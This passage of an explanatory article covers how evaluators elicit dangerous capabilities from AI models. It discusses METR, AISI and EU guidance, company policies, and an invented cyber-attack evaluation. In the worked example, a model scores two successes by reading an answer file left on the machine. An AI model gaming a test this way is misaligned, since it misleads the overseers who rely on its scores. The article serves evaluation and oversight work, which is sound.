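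METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", because it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as described. The guidelines are part of an example protocol for testing agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, still recommends that protocol for further guidance.

For token limits, METR (2024) recommends a computing budget of at least twice what human labor would cost for the same task. If an expert charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour task gets at least $1,600, far above the $10 or so per attempt in AISI's token-limit tests.

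### AISI's protocol

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses more on experimental design. The researchers first establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot study. They also check that test answers haven't leaked into the development material, and allow for differences between the development and test tasks.

In the next step, which AISI calls elicitation craftsmanship, researchers fix egregious failures, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help, including chain of thought. They record both successful and failed methods in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

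AISI says that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The experiments on prompt formats had the same result, so an evaluator should optimize the prompt again for each new model instead of reusing the one that worked best on an earlier model.

Both organisations have evaluators read transcripts. As UK AISI explains elsewhere, a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why, and a refusal or trouble with a tool may be weak evidence about ability. Reynolds and McDonell made much the same point about French that GPT-3 left untranslated.

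AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge, and computing budget. One model may therefore need several scores, such as one for a novice with a chat window and another for a funded team with its own harness.

### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". Examples in Appendix 3.2 include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and extra compute at test time. Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, and also match the harnesses and tools they expect people to use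 with the model.

The chapter also says that evaluation teams need enough time, and it gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Teams also need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must describe how it elicited the model and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Developers must also add a safety margin for under-elicitation, but the chapter doesn't give its size or a formula for it.

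Companies' frameworks are less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, for instance with capability evaluations, but sets no detailed rule for elicitation. According to its changelog, version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped earlier specifics such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer. It substituted a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would affect the results.

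Anthropic had reason to want flexibility, since a fixed percentage can become outdated, but outsiders can check a percentage more easily than a judgment about adversaries. Detailed rules don't guarantee thorough elicitation. In the policy's public history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which papers had made famous two years earlier. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

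In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI plans to run cheap, scalable evaluations often and rigorous "deep dives" less often.

Outsiders can learn more from what a company reports about testing each model than from a promise in its safety framework to use state-of-the-art methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) examines this reporting. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts in some tests related to biological and other weapons.

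### A worked evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a small criminal group break into company networks. The developer will add safeguards if the model can complete 65% of a set of simulated break-ins that would take an expert one to eight hours. All the figures in this example are made up.

The evaluator has 240 of these tasks. It holds out 100 at random for the final test, uses another 100 for development and saves the remaining 40 for training. It works with a helpful-only version of the model.

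With a simple harness and one attempt per task, the model solves 18 of the 100 development tasks. The evaluator reads the 82 failures and finds 30 in which the model never properly attempted the task. In 14 of these, the model stopped to ask an imaginary user for permission; in 10, the harness cut off the instructions; and in 6, the software couldn't read the model's commands.

The model solved 18 of the 70 tasks it attempted, or 26%. If it had also solved the 30 tasks it did not attempt, it would have scored 48% on all 100. After the evaluator fixed the three problems, the score rose to 27%, which suggests that most of the remaining failures have other causes.

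Next, the evaluator tries eight versions of the prompt. Some change only the layout or the order of the tool descriptions. Others change what kind of document the prompt appears to be, for example by presenting the task as an unfinished report from a professional security test. Scores range from 22% to 35%. The evaluator runs the best version three more times and gets an average of 32%, so its original score was partly luck.

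The evaluator then raises the token limit from 5 million to 50 million so the model can reason and act for longer, which increases the score to 43%. A limit of 100 million increases it only to 44%, so the evaluator goes back to 50 million. It allows five attempts per task, since a real attacker could retry. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on good solutions to the 40 training tasks.

| Set-up | Development tasks solved |
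|---|---|
| Simple harness, one attempt | 18% |
| Non-attempts fixed | 27% |
| Best prompt, averaged over reruns | 32% |
| Ten times as many tokens | 43% |
| Five attempts per task | 54% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 other tasks | 57% |

The evaluator now writes down the exact set-up and scoring rules, then runs the held-out tasks. The model solves 49. Six of the failures were server crashes, and the model solves three of those tasks on a rerun. Two of the successes came from an answer file left on the machine, so the evaluator counts them as failures. The final score is 50%.

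The held-out score is seven points below the last development score. Some of the difference is chance, and some probably comes from choosing prompts and settings that happened to suit the development tasks. The evaluator shouldn't adjust the prompt and rerun the held-out tasks, because that would make them development tasks too.

A useful report would include at least these figures:

| What to report | Result |
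|---|---|
| Best set-up, held-out tasks | 50% (95% interval: 40–60%) |
| Simple harness, held-out tasks | 17% |
| Range across eight prompts, development tasks | 22–35% |
| Effort | Three people for 20 working days, $20,000 of computing |
| Gain from the last five days of work | 3 points |
| Margin for later improvement | 12 points |

The best score shows what the model can do, and the range across prompts shows how badly an evaluator who tried only one might have misjudged it. The effort spent on elicitation and the size of the last gain help readers guess how much capability is left to find. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much each further unit of engineering effort would add.

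The margin here comes from an older model, which the evaluator scored at 30% a year ago and at 42% when retesting it with current methods. Adding those 12 points to the new model's 50% gives 62%, just under the 65% threshold. But adding them to the top of the confidence interval gives 72%. Under METR's protocol, the evaluator would then collect more evidence or treat the model as above the threshold. Bringing the 72% below 65% would take more than 1,000 held-out tasks if the score stayed at 50%, so adding the safeguards would probably take fewer resources.

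A margin based on one old model is weakly supported and may be too small, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. A developer could get better evidence by recording every retest and checking its past margins against what people later achieved, as METR recommends.

### When to stop

If the model passes the threshold in a sound test with a simple harness, the evaluator can stop. Further elicitation would show how far above the threshold the model is, but it wouldn't change the immediate decision. Extensive elicitation is only necessary when a developer wants to claim that a model lacks an ability.

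For that claim, the evaluator should at least match the effort of realistic misusers. In the worked example, the criminal group could probably write prompts and pay for five attempts, but it would need the weights or a training service to fine-tune the model. If it can get neither, 54% is the more relevant development score for this threat, though the fine-tuned result is still a useful check for ability that the prompts missed.

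Misusers' abilities will also change while the model is in use. A harness that takes experts a month to build today may be free to download next year. The evaluator should therefore match the tools and skills misusers could plausibly have before the next test, which is another reason to leave a margin.

Diminishing returns are a second sign that it may be time to stop. In the example, doubling the token limit from 50 million to 100 million added one point. But a flat curve only shows that one approach has stopped helping. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness helped GPT-6 Astra far more than extra reasoning did. Before stopping, an evaluator should try at least one different kind of change, such as a new harness after a series of new prompts.

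METR's test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Under this test, evaluators don't have to rule out every lucky discovery, since a team that tried 100 strategies might well find one that worked.

Sometimes an evaluator runs out of time before finishing the search. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Small changes to the harness were still raising performance substantially when METR's access ended, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR therefore said it couldn't confidently give an upper limit on what the models could do, which was the right way to report the result. The EU code's 20 business days would have given METR longer, although no fixed period suits every model.

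### Objections

Doing all this is expensive. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and it acknowledges that finding and correcting failures during the test can take a lot of work. Developers can limit the cost by running cheap tests often and saving the full procedure for models that come near a threshold. This works only if the cheap tests can show that a model is getting close. GPT-4o's basic score on InterCode-CTF, for instance, would have been a poor predictor of its later score.

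Part of the score may also come from the harness. METR sensibly lets evaluators give the model general facts that help on every task, such as the date or how its tools work, but counts it as a real failure if the model needs a hint for one particular task. Tools that an attacker could also install can stay in, as long as the evaluator describes the score as that of the model with those tools. It also helps to rerun the test without each major part of the harness, as Turtayev and colleagues did. Evaluators should read the successes as carefully as the failures, because METR warns that wrongly calling failures spurious will make the score too high.

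A third worry is that extreme effort will push harmless models over a threshold. A team with millions of dollars may get results that no plausible misuser could. The EU code's minimum standard of matching relevant misusers is a reasonable way to address this, but reporting scores at several levels of effort is better. Decision-makers can then see whether the model reaches the threshold after an afternoon's work or only after a month. If only the expert team can get it there, the developer could reasonably focus on securing the weights, since stealing them would be the main way for someone else to repeat that work.

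Better elicitation can itself speed up AI progress. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* says that evaluators create unwarranted confidence if they do too little elicitation, but help make models more capable if they do a lot of it in public. Evaluators can reduce the second problem by publishing the score and how much effort went into elicitation, while sharing the harness only with the developer and other trusted testers. However, outsiders then can't reproduce the result.

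None of this proves that an ability is absent, but evaluators can still make the narrower claim that a given amount of competent effort didn't find it and that they know of no easy way to do better. When they can't say even that, the cautious course is to act as if the model may have the ability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it hadn't yet released.

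Such a claim also needs an expiry date. Under the EU code, developers must update their risk report when a change, such as new tools or more computing at test time, materially undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. For their most capable models, they generally have to update it at least every six months.
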